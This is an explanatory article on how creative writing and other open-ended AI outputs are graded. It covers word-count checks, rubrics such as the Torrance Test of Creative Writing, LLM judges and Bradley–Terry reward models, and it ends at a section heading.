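# Learned graders and rule-based evaluation for creative writing and other open-ended AI outputs

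## What is being graded, and by what kinds of grader

The machine grading of creative text is a branch of language-model evaluation that deals with open-ended outputs, meaning responses to tasks with many good answers, such as writing a short story, a metaphor or a wedding speech. Language models produce such text faster than people can read it, so developers leave much of the grading to software. In rule-based evaluation, someone states the criteria in advance, and a program, a person or a language model applies them. A learned grader uses no written criteria. It is a model fitted to many human judgments, and its parameters encode whatever standard of quality those judgments contain. Many schemes combine the two approaches.

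### Why a story has no answer key

A maths problem is the easy case. The checking program extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the key. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, write the whole rule in one line, with y for the correct answer and ŷ for the model's:

R(ŷ, y) = 1 if ŷ is equivalent to y, and −1 otherwise.

Checking whether two answers are equivalent takes more than comparing characters, since a program that did only that would treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different numbers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that rule-based maths checkers have a precision of at least 0.99, so an answer they accept is almost always right. Their average recall is 0.86 to 0.93, so on average they reject 7 to 14% of correct answers. Computing these figures requires knowing whether each answer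 is correct, which someone can establish by redoing the algebra.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) paired stories that users of a Reddit forum had written to the same prompt, and labelled the one with more upvotes as preferred. One prompt reads: "In 50 words or fewer, write a story with a twist ending." In the preferred story, a woman sings on stage to thunderous applause, then opens the microphone, pours out shampoo and washes her hair, revealing that she has been in the shower all along. In the rejected story, God and Satan have fought many times, sometimes for years. This time Satan wins for good, and in the last sentence he smears God's blood over the walls of a white room in an asylum.

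An answer key would not work here, because two people could each write a good story without a sentence in common. A file of past winners would not help much either, since a close copy of the shower story would be a worse answer than the original. Gupta and Joshi note that errors in grading open-ended writing include misspecified criteria as well as wrong verdicts, so a grader can apply its criteria correctly and still misjudge the writing.

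The difference is a matter of degree. Jia and colleagues describe a spectrum with maths and coding at one end, less structured question answering in the middle and creative writing at the other end. Even without an answer key, some opinions are better than others. Fein and colleagues cite a 1982 psychological work by Teresa Amabile in which expert readers agreed closely when they ranked prose and poetry.

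### What the grades are for

One use of graders is to compare models. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, June 2026) used a language model to judge stories in pairs, showing it each pair in both orders, and converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. On one set of prompts, the human-written stories came third, behind those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

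A grader can also choose among drafts. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and used a grader to rank them. A writing tool built this way would show its user only the top-ranked story.

The most demanding use of a grader is reinforcement learning, in which the grades shape the model itself. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, the grader scores each, and the training procedure makes the better ones more likely. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), each response is reinforced according to its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Only differences within the group count, so the model learns nothing if every draft gets seven out of ten. Random grading errors tend to average out in a ranking built on thousands of comparisons, but training can reinforce a grader's quirk if the model learns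 to trigger it, because GRPO, as Gupta and Joshi observe, amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

### Four graders and two stories

The simplest grader is a program that checks a countable property of the text. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, including a maximum word count. It contrasts these with "write with a funny tone", for which the standard is unclear. If the program counts words by splitting the text at spaces, the shower story has 50 words and the asylum story has 48. Both pass, and the check measures nothing else about them.

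Even so, a word count depends on what counts as a word. The counter in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits at spaces and includes headings, so a one-word title would push the shower story over the limit. A counter that also splits at apostrophes gives 50 words for the asylum story, because it counts "don't" and "God's" as two words each. Fein and colleagues dropped every story of fewer than 50 words, so the asylum story belongs in their collection only under a count like the second.

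A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points or weights, whose scores combine into one grade. *Autorubric* (March 2026), a software framework, calls a rubric analytic if it scores the criteria separately and holistic if it asks for one overall score. A minimal analytic rubric for the LitBench prompt would have two items: the story keeps to the limit, and it ends in a twist. Both stories meet these criteria. The concert turns out to be a shower, and the cosmic war is probably a patient's delusion. To separate the stories, the rubric needs criteria for what makes one twist better than another, and different criteria could favour different stories. The shower story plants clues in its curtains and its echo. The asylum ending is a larger reversal but a more worn one, so it would probably lose points under the rubric of Rajendhran and colleagues, which penalises predictability.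 That rubric also penalises mechanical errors, which both stories contain. The first drifts between past and present tense, and the second has God and Satan fighting "between before".

An LLM judge is a general large language model prompted to grade, without being trained for that grading task. The prompt can specify a standard or leave it open. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) prompts Gemini to pick the better of two stories by their fit to the prompt, coherence, imagery, tension and narrative substance. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts for their judges. In one, they ask only for a comparison of creative writing quality. In another, they ask which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and list "clever twists or satisfying conclusions" among the things readers there like. The same model could choose differently between the shower and asylum stories under these two prompts without inconsistency,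 because the first calls for its own judgment of quality and the second for a prediction of how Reddit users would vote.

A reward model is a learned grader whose score developers use, or mean to use, to train a model or select its outputs. Developers train the reward model on preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one people preferred), adjusting it until the preferred responses tend to score higher. Given the prompt and the shower story, it might return 1.3, and for the asylum story 0.4. The higher score is a prediction that people like those who supplied the labels would prefer the shower story, but it comes without a reason. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs themselves, they found that winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many losers felt dry or confusing. The shower story fits the description of the winners, but it could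 equally have scored higher because the asylum story has broken grammar.

Some reward models, called generative reward models, give their verdict in words, with or without written reasoning first. Jia and colleagues built one that writes principles for the pair it is comparing, then a critique, then two scores between 0 and 10. Its output resembles a rubric with comments, but it was rewarded in training for agreeing with human labels.

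### Three choices in a grading scheme

These graders differ in who sets the standard, who applies it to the text, and how partial scores are combined into one grade. A designer can decide separately whether each of these is fixed by rule or learned from data.

People can write the grading standards, as with the *POLARIS* rubric, or a reward model can learn them from readers' votes, as with one trained on LitBench. A language model can also write them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o use reference answers to draft 7 to 20 criteria for each of thousands of medical and scientific questions.

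The usual contrast between rules and learning blurs when a learned model applies a written rule. "The story ends in a twist" is a stated criterion, but a language model applies it using an unwritten notion of a twist that it learned in training. A language model grading with a rubric therefore combines a fixed standard with learned application, whereas a program that checks a word limit has a fixed standard and applies it by rule.

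For the combination, Gunjal and colleagues tried two methods. Their explicit version has a judge mark each criterion j as met (c = 1) or unmet (c = 0) and takes a weighted average:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Suppose the twist prompt has two essential criteria, the limit and the twist, and an optional one for clean prose. A story that meets only the first two scores 2.0/2.3, or 0.87, and on a strict reading both stories get that score. Grading against a maths key is the special case with a single criterion, which compares the answer with the key. In the implicit version, the judge receives the whole list and returns one mark from 1 to 10, so the model weighs the criteria itself. This version did best overall in the paper's experiments, though the paper acknowledges that fixed weights are easier to interpret.

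Developers can also use human ratings to learn how to combine the scores. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) wrote nine questions about conversations with an IT help system, had a language model answer them, and trained a small neural network to predict individual human judges' ratings from its answers. On a scale of 1 to 4, the typical error in predicting overall satisfaction fell below 0.5, about half that of the language model's unadjusted rating. Help-desk dialogue is very different from fiction, but in principle the same method could weight the answers differently for a reader who loves surprise and one who dislikes gore.

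| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who applies it | How partial scores combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit, Zhou and colleagues | The writer of the instruction | A program | One pass or fail |
| Story rubric, Rajendhran and colleagues | The researchers, in writing | An LLM judge, with programs for length and repetition | Fixed formula |
| Rubric per question, Gunjal and colleagues | A language model, from reference answers | An LLM judge | Fixed weights, or the judge's overall mark |
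| Nine dialogue questions, Hashemi and colleagues | The researchers, in writing | A language model | Network fitted to human ratings |
| Reward model, Fein and colleagues | Reddit voters, through preference pairs | The trained model | Inside the model |

A fixed formula can give criteria different weights in practice from the ones written in it. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study judges that express each verdict as a degree of confidence. For each criterion, they measure the gap between the judge's average score for responses that satisfy it and its average for those that don't. If that gap is 20 points for the word limit and 5 for the twist, the word limit counts four times as much, even though the rubric weights them equally. Evening out the gaps made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly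 fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because the correction also magnifies noise in criteria on which the judge barely separated good responses from bad.

Studies disagree on how much the weights matter. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) derives them from a language model's comparisons of which criterion is more important, and reports gains of up to 5.79% over equal weights in picking the preferred response. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the verdicts on them fixed, varied only how the verdicts were combined, and found no consistent improvement. The 5.79% gain is a best case, so the two results are not far apart, and they suggest that the choice of criteria matters more than the weights. No set of weights could separate the two stories, for example, because their partial scores are identical.

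### Pairwise accuracy

The usual test of a grader on open-ended text is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the grader picks the preferred response. For a grader that scores one text at a time, a pair counts as correct when the preferred text gets the higher score. The imaginary reward model above gets the twist pair right because it gives the preferred text 1.3 and the other 0.4. The word counter gives both texts the same score, so it gets no credit. Guessing gives 50%, so the useful range is 50% to 100%.

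A grader can pick the right text for a poor reason. One that always chose the longer text would also get the twist pair right, because the correct choice is two words longer. In the pairs that Fein and colleagues first assembled, the preferred story was the longer one 65.25% of the time, so they removed pairs until length stopped predicting the preference. Presentation order can also affect the result. Jia and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first response the higher score in around 60% of cases, which is why careful testers show an LLM judge each pair in both orders.

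The figure also depends heavily on which pairs are used. Gunjal and colleagues made theirs by deliberately altering approved medical answers, so each pair had a known difference. Two stories that readers liked may have no such difference. In mid-2025 Jia and colleagues tested one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on several sets of pairs. Its pairwise accuracy was 94.3% on RewardBench, a general benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety, and 90.8% on the Chinese part of that benchmark's multilingual version, but 56.4% on pairs of Chinese creative and cultural writing.

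## Grading by stated criteria

Stated criteria range from mechanical ones, such as a word limit, to interpretive ones, such as a question about subtext. A program can check a mechanical criterion and get the same result every time, but the property it checks may have little to do with whether the story is good. Interpretive criteria are closer to what readers care about, but a person or a model has to read the story to apply them.

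### What a program can check

Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, set language models tasks such as writing a story about an android maintenance worker who believes she is the last human alive. The story must be in the second person, contain the phrase "cold silicon dawn" and end with her opening a hidden room full of sleeping children. A program can check for the phrase with a text search and guess fairly well whether the story is in the second person by counting "you", but checking the ending requires a reader. The phrase check, like a word-limit check, shows only that the model followed an instruction, so a story passes whether the model inserts the phrase at random or builds towards it.

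A grader can instead use a list of stock phrases to count words that a story should avoid. In *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), creative-writing experts read stories by that year's models and kept meeting the same words, among them "tendrils", "etched" and "inky darkness". A programmer could turn the experts' complaints into a list in a few minutes, and the count would show how far a story shares the habits of 2023 models. But it would also penalize a human writer who had a good reason to mention tendrils, and it would miss a stale idea in fresh wording. One expert said that a story by Claude avoided overused expressions although "its ideas and themes are hackneyed".

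Other programs measure repetition or variety without a list. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares seven automatic scores with human ratings on 11 qualities for 200 short stories, half written by people and half by five language models. Some of the scores were novelty formulas, while others measured how varied a story's vocabulary was or how often its sentences repeated a grammatical pattern. Most correlations with the human ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. The highest, 0.29, was between repetitive sentence structure and the rating for elaboration, possibly because descriptive passages contain many parallel sentences.

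Word overlap compares a text with a reference that someone has approved. A simple version takes every pair of neighbouring words in the new text and computes the share that also occur in the reference. If the reference is "the audience was a shower curtain", the nonsensical "the audience was a shower invoice" matches on four of its five pairs and scores 80%. "Her fans were all bathroom tiles" makes much the same joke and scores 0%. Overlap is informative when good answers resemble one another, as translations of the same sentence tend to. It is a poor guide even for factual questions about literature. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (Liu, Bahja and Lee, 2026) cites *LiteraryQA*, a 2025 test of question answering about literary works, in which overlap scores tracked human judgments only weakly. For a story, high overlap mostly shows that it resembles one earlier story.

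Counting does better when the criterion is close to a count. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, studied 200 short Persian literary texts, often a single sentence long, that five people had rated. The number of different content words in a text correlated at 0.67 with its rating for elaboration. On the human-written texts, this count did significantly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest LLM judge overall in the comparison. The definition of elaboration included lexical richness, though, so the count measured nearly the same thing the raters were judging. A jumble of unrelated nouns could also score highly, so the researchers designed a separate check for well-formed text.

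### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

The Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW) consists of yes-or-no questions that only a reader can answer. Chakrabarty and colleagues modelled it on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, psychological tests from 1966 that score people's ideas for fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The TTCW applies these four headings to the finished story rather than to a person's thinking. The researchers asked eight people with credentials in fiction, including professors, graduate students and a screenwriter, to propose measures under the four headings, then sorted the 126 proposals into 14 groups and wrote one question for each.

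They then assembled 48 stories. *The New Yorker* had published 12 of them between August 2020 and May 2023, including stories by Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 more from one-sentence summaries of those stories' plots, expanding each draft to within 200 words of the original's length. Ten new experts (university writing teachers, literary agents and writers with graduate degrees) read the stories in groups of four, with no authors named. Three experts read each group, answering all 14 questions about each story and justifying every answer, which produced 2,016 verdicts.

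The table gives the percentage of "yes" verdicts for each source of stories. The last column gives the experts' agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees.

| Test | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fluency** | | | | | |
| Appropriate, balanced pacing | 94.4 | 61.1 | 52.8 | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Balance of scene and summary | 91.7 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 8.3 | 0.27 |
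| Sophisticated idiom, metaphor or allusion | 88.9 | 13.9 | 36.1 | 5.6 | 0.37 |
| Natural and earned ending | 91.7 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 8.3 | 0.48 |
| Elements form a unified, satisfying whole | 91.7 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 0.27 |
| **Flexibility** | | | | | |
| Diverse and convincing perspectives | 72.2 | 19.4 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 0.44 |
| Balance of inner life and outward action | 91.7 | 36.1 | 19.4 | 16.7 | 0.32 |
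| Turns both surprising and appropriate | 88.9 | 30.6 | 19.4 | 11.1 | 0.39 |
| **Originality** | | | | | |
| Original idea for an average reader | 75.0 | 11.1 | 19.4 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Freedom from clichés | 91.7 | 19.4 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.40 |
| Original form | 63.9 | 0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.41 |
| **Elaboration** | | | | | |
| World believable to the senses | 94.4 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 16.7 | 0.33 |
| Characters as complex as they need to be | 61.1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
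| Subtext as well as surface meaning | 88.9 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| **Average** | 84.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 8.7 | 0.41 |

A *New Yorker* story passed 11.9 of the 14 tests on average. Stories by Claude 1.3 and GPT-4 passed about four, and those by GPT-3.5 about one. Even the *New Yorker* stories did not have a perfect pass rate on any test, and only 61% of the verdicts on their characters were favourable.

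An average agreement of 0.41 counts as moderate. For comparison, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites a mean of 0.17 from 48 studies of how well scientific reviewers agree about manuscripts. The experts agreed most on subtext and original ideas, which sound like the most interpretive questions, and least on coherence and the balance of scene and summary. They may have agreed on subtext partly because the professional stories nearly always passed that test and the model stories nearly always failed it.

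The experts agreed more on how many tests a story passed than on the individual tests. Their totals had a correlation of 0.69, so Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend using all 14 tests as a set. But two experts who both report ten passes could still disagree on as many as eight tests. The wide gap between professional and model stories probably also explains some of the correlation, so the figure is weak evidence that the totals could separate one *New Yorker* story from another.

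The researchers also put the 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. They told each model to list the relevant elements of the story before answering, and compared its answers with the majority verdict of the three experts. The average kappa was 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude, so the models agreed with the experts about as often as they would have by chance. The highest kappa on any single test was 0.31, for GPT-4 on clichés. All these results, including the pass rates, are for models from 2023 and are now out of date.

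### Later attempts with newer models

In *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had the judge compare each model's story with the *New Yorker* original. For each of the 14 tests, the judge read the two stories in both orders and rated the model's version on a five-step scale from significantly worse to significantly better. A story passed the test if it was on balance no more than slightly worse than the original. When Claude 3.5 ranked the three model stories for each plot by number of passes, it reached a pairwise accuracy of 0.75 against the experts' rankings, compared with 0.64 when it used the prompts from 2023.

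Three stories for each of 12 plots give only 36 pairs, so the improvement is 27 correct pairs instead of 23. The researchers had also searched for the pass mark that gave the best fit. The method aligned well with human ratings on a separate set of 50 stories, but it looks sensitive to small choices such as the number of points on the rating scale. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, the rank correlation with the experts was 0.22 on a five-point scale, −0.07 on a three-point scale and 0.01 on a seven-point scale.

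Aleman Manzanarez, Monroy and colleagues (2026), in *Literary Language Mashup*, had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and ChatGPT-4o grade the same 48 stories. They replaced the 14 tests with GrAImes, a list of 15 questions about literary quality, technique and commercial appeal. All three judges rated the *New Yorker* stories highest, as the experts had, but they put Claude 1.3's stories near the bottom with GPT-3.5's, whereas the experts had given Claude 1.3 slightly more passes than GPT-4. The *New Yorker* stories had been public for years and may have been in the judges' training data. The researchers could compare marks directly on six Spanish microfictions by human writers. Five literature scholars gave these an average of about 2.6 out of 5 and the language models about 3.8, with little agreement on individual texts.

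Liu and colleagues used language models to mark 263,911 long stories from 1 to 10 on each of the 14 questions. They had each reviewer answer one question at a time, so that a single overall impression wouldn't determine all 14 marks. One of the three reviewers, Qwen3-80B, still gave the top mark in 93% of cases, so they dropped it. The remaining two agreed weakly, with a coefficient of 0.206, where 1 is full agreement. There were no human ratings to show which of the two was more accurate.

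Inflated marks are a problem for any criterion. The LLM judge that Tutone and colleagues tested gave every model-written story 5 out of 5 for originality, and the human-written ones 4.68 on average. Human readers rated the two groups almost equally, averaging 3.18 for the model-written stories and 3.13 for the human-written ones. Among the human-written stories, where the judge's marks varied more, its ranking correlated with the readers' at 0.31 for elaboration and 0.01 for surprise. Newer models can evidently tell published fiction from weak machine fiction, but none of these attempts shows one reproducing expert answers question by question.

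### Adding up the scores

The weights in a rubric can be negative, so that a fault subtracts from the total. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) uses such rubrics to grade answers to research questions, with 16 to 77 criteria per task, each marked from 0 to 4. In its worked example, the grader gives marks of 4 and 2 for two strengths weighted 10 and 5, which earns 50 of a possible 60 points. A fault subtracts 30 points, so the grade is 100 × (50 − 30)/60, or 33.3.

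A total also lets strengths offset weaknesses. Suppose a grader marks two stories from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The first gets 4 on every criterion, and the second gets 5, 5, 5, 3 and 1. The first wins by 20 to 19, but readers may well prefer the second, for instance if its voice, language and ending are superb and its only serious fault is a thin setting.

Combining the same marks differently can change the result. Halving the weight of the last criterion puts the uneven story ahead by 18.5 to 18. Squaring each mark before adding, to reward excellence, puts it ahead by 85 to 80. Multiplying the marks heavily penalizes the single 1, so the even story wins by 1,024 to 375. Choosing a rule means deciding how far a brilliant passage makes up for a bad one, which is an opinion about fiction that can't be derived from the marks.

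Offsetting also happens in real marking. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) examines a Korean writing rubric on which language models' essays outscored students' essays by 18.35 points on average. The models gained 23.39 points on 12 criteria and lost 5.04 on the other four. Students scored higher for natural Korean and creative expression, but those criteria reduced the models' lead by only 1.18 and 0.75 points. The models gained 8.19 points on two formal criteria alone. A reader who cared mostly about natural and inventive language could accept every mark and still reject the overall result.

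Overlapping criteria also distort a total, because they can count the same strength or flaw more than once. A story with an abrupt ending, for example, might fail both the ending test and the coherence test of the TTCW. Chakrabarty and colleagues think such overlap is very likely but did not measure it. *Not All Criteria Matter* describes a remedy that gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to agree, but notes that this method does not account for how important each criterion is.

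### Meeting the requirements and writing well

Singh and colleagues scored instruction-following and writing quality separately, so the two can be compared. They gave 160 story tasks to six open-weight models, once with all the requirements in a single message and once with them spread over five to nine messages. In the second condition, a model had to work each new requirement into a story it had already begun. An LLM judge, usually Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6-Terra, marked the final story against a checklist of the requirements and rated its craft, structure, originality, effectiveness in the genre and characterisation, each from 1 to 5.

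Spreading the requirements over several messages lowered the checklist score from 0.85 to 0.74 and the mark for structure from 3.23 to 2.76. In 180 pairs, both versions of a story met the same share of the requirements, so a checklist would score them equally and miss the differences in quality between them. The single-message stories scored 0.24 points higher on structure, while the others scored 0.36 higher on originality and 0.23 higher on characterisation.

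Three people rated 50 pairs drawn from the whole experiment. Like the judge, they found the single-message stories better structured, by 0.53 points. They also leaned towards the single-message stories on originality, though not decisively, while the judge leaned slightly the other way across the experiment. The structure result is therefore more trustworthy than the originality result, at least for the fairly small models in the study.

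The researchers also combined the two scores by rescaling the structure mark to run from 0 to 1 and multiplying it by the checklist score. A story that meets every requirement but has the lowest structure mark therefore gets 0, whereas averaging the scores would have given it half marks.

### The case for criteria, and its limits

People can inspect a written criterion, dispute it, and correct or replace it. When Singh and colleagues checked 36 of their tasks by hand, they found and repaired a systematic defect in the checklists that a language model had written. Chakrabarty and colleagues could see from their own questions that the TTCW leans towards Western literary fiction. The perspective test works against stories that stay with one viewpoint, and the ending test would count against Brechtian plays that deliberately deny the audience a resolution.

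Readers can inspect the wording of a stated criterion more easily than the way a grader applies it. Modarres and colleagues paraphrased their questions without changing the criteria and had the same models grade the same texts again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new scores correlated with its old ones at only 0.36 for elaboration and 0.33 for fluency. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* likewise cautions that a breakdown by criterion explains how a total score arose, but not why a reader gave a particular mark.

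Teachers have long argued over whether to mark essays criterion by criterion or with one holistic judgment. *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007) reviewed 75 studies of rubrics for student work. It concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially when they are analytic, specific to the topic and accompanied by examples or training for the markers, but that a rubric does not by itself make the judgment valid. Markers who consistently apply the same narrow list of criteria will agree with one another but may still overlook what makes an essay good.

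The TTCW study contains a small comparison of the two approaches, since the experts also ranked the four stories in each group by overall preference. They put a *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time, in line with the pass rates. The rankings separated Claude 1.3 and GPT-4 more clearly than the 14 questions did, because the two models had almost equal pass rates but Claude was nearly twice as likely as GPT-4 to come second.

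In *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), a paper on university coursework, the education researcher Royce Sadler gives reasons to expect such gaps. Markers can judge a piece of work brilliant overall even though it doesn't excel on each criterion, and the reverse also happens. He argues that any preset list is a selection from a much larger pool of possible criteria, and that a different selection could lead to a different grade. The criteria overlap, and markers must interpret their terms for each piece of work. Some criteria become relevant only when a marker reads a particular piece. For example, a teacher who assigns a story with a twist might not think to list planted clues as a criterion until a student's story includes one.

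## How a grader is learned from human preferences

A developer who can't list everything that makes a story good can instead collect readers' choices between stories and fit a model to those choices. Readers don't have to explain their choices, so the model can in principle learn qualities that they respond to but couldn't name. It can just as easily learn anything else that correlates with being chosen, such as length or an early posting time.

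### From preference pairs to scores

A scalar reward model learns from preference pairs to give each text a single number. To build one, the developer takes a pretrained language model and adds a final layer that converts its internal representation of a text into a score. Fein and colleagues built theirs this way and trained all its parameters, including the original language model's. The model scores each response in a pair independently of the other.

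Training needs a rule that connects two scores to one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare two at a time. It makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference between their scores. If d is A's score minus B's, the logistic function turns that difference into a probability:

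P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose that, partway through training, the model gives the shower story a score of 1.2 and the asylum story 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that readers prefer the shower story is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or 0.69. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the readers' actual choice. Readers did prefer the shower story, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability of the actual choice would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the standard procedure, in which training minimises the average loss over all the pairs.

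The update pushes the preferred story's score up and the other's down. The size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the wrong choice, which is 0.31 here. It would be 0.69 if the scores were reversed and only 0.05 if the shower story already led by three points, so the pairs the model gets wrong have the most influence. If one update moves the scores to 1.25 and 0.35, the probability given to the preferred story rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34.

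However, the training program can't change one story's score in isolation. It changes the model's parameters, which also shifts the scores of other texts with similar features. An update that raises the shower story's score by giving more credit for late reveals will also raise the scores of other stories with late reveals. This is how the model learns to score stories it has never seen. An update might instead raise the shower story's score by giving more credit for clean grammar.

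With only one pair and one label, training would push the two scores apart without limit, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. Disagreement between readers prevents this. If seven out of ten readers prefer the first of two stories, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.7, which means a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap therefore reflects the share of readers who prefer a story, not how much better it is, so a small improvement that every reader notices produces a bigger gap than a large one that divides them.

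Adding 100 to every score would leave all the differences unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The model also assumes that preferences are transitive, so people who prefer A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper on preference learning, notes that real preferences violate both this assumption and the assumption that they depend only on score differences. For example, three readers might rank a comic, a sad and a strange story differently. The first ranks them in that order, the second ranks them sad, strange, comic, and the third ranks them strange, comic, sad. Two of the three then prefer comic to sad, two prefer sad to strange, and two prefer strange to comic. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) raises this objection to giving each text a single score.

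Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. They show that Bradley–Terry training does this and that an ordinary binary classifier can be used instead. The right order is enough for choosing the best of several responses, but GRPO also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, because it rewards each response according to how far its score is from the group's mean.

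### Scores and verdicts

The simplest generative reward model reads two stories, labelled A and B, and outputs one letter. Fein and colleagues trained such a model, shuffling the order of the stories so that favouring one position wouldn't help. They trained another to write its reasoning before the letter, with explanations by GPT-4.1 as examples. On the same Reddit data, the best scalar model and the letter-only model both reached a pairwise accuracy of about 78%, and the one that wrote its reasoning first reached 72%.

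*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a large difference in the other direction. On 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese creative writing, scalar models scored 52.7% and generative models that reason first scored 81.8%. But the 52.7% is an average of four models over both languages, and the 81.8% is the score of the best of three models in its better language. Averaged in the same way, the generative models score about 65%.

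Even that gap is hard to attribute to the design, because the models also differ in their training data, and one of the scalar models, with 7 billion parameters, came from a project on mathematical reasoning. Its English results are identical to those of a 27-billion-parameter general model in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Two generative models of the same size and family scored 56.8% and 81.8% on the English pairs, so reasoning can't fully explain the better result. Fein and colleagues provide the cleaner comparison because they used the same pairs throughout, but their reasoning model learned by imitating explanations, and one rewarded for correct verdicts might do better.

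*UniCreative* (2026) describes a generative model that writes criteria suited to the prompt before comparing two texts. The paper reports 80.7% agreement with human preferences, against about 78% for the best scalar models on the same benchmark. The lead is small, and the more common argument for such models is that they give reasons. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) criticizes existing story graders for returning scores or preferences without explaining why one story is better. A developer can check a written reason, although it may not be what produced the verdict.

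Comparing texts in pairs also takes more computation. A scalar model can rank 64 drafts by reading each once. Comparing every draft with every other takes 2,016 comparisons, or 4,032 if each pair is judged in both orders, and the results can still be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Where the labels come from

Upvotes are easy to collect in large numbers, but the older story in a pair has had more time to gain them. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the story with more votes was the newer one. They tested their filters by training small models on less carefully selected data. With about 395,000 pairs formed without regard to posting time, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With over a million pairs that followed the time rule but had no correction for length, it levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly favoured longer stories. Their final set of 43,827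 pairs gave better results than either. A story can still win votes through its author's reputation or a joke that suits the forum.

Researchers who pay for comparisons can choose the raters and ask them directly about quality. They can also hide the authors' names and show both texts at the same time, which removes the advantage of an early posting. But the two texts may differ in many ways, and the label doesn't show which difference determined the rater's choice. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, add that raters usually can't reject both texts, so the preferred text may only be the better of two poor ones.

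Researchers can also have annotators rate each text numerically and turn the ratings into pairs afterwards. Ying and colleagues gave 11 annotators eight hours of training and had them rate texts from 0 to 3. A 3 was for creative, stylistically fluent work and a 2 was for competent but predictable work. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point. A reward model fitted to such ratings would therefore learn the annotators' understanding of a written standard. Ratings also don't remove the problem of length. The researchers describe their pairs as matched for length, but the standard deviation of length was three times as large for the preferred English texts as for the rejected ones.

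Raters also use scales differently. In one group of professional writers, one writer's median score for unedited AI drafts was 7 out of 10 and another's was 2. The usual remedy is to subtract the rater's mean from each score and divide by the rater's standard deviation. This makes scores from harsh and generous raters comparable, but it would also erase a real difference in quality if one rater received better drafts.

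Researchers can also create preference pairs by having an expert editor improve a draft, then labeling the edited version as preferred. Since both versions tell much the same story, most of the differences between them are changes the editor chose to make. Each pair therefore gives more information than a vote between unrelated stories, but editing is slow and expensive. Editorial habit also confounds the labels, because anything editors routinely do will look like an improvement.

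### The Writing Quality Reward Model

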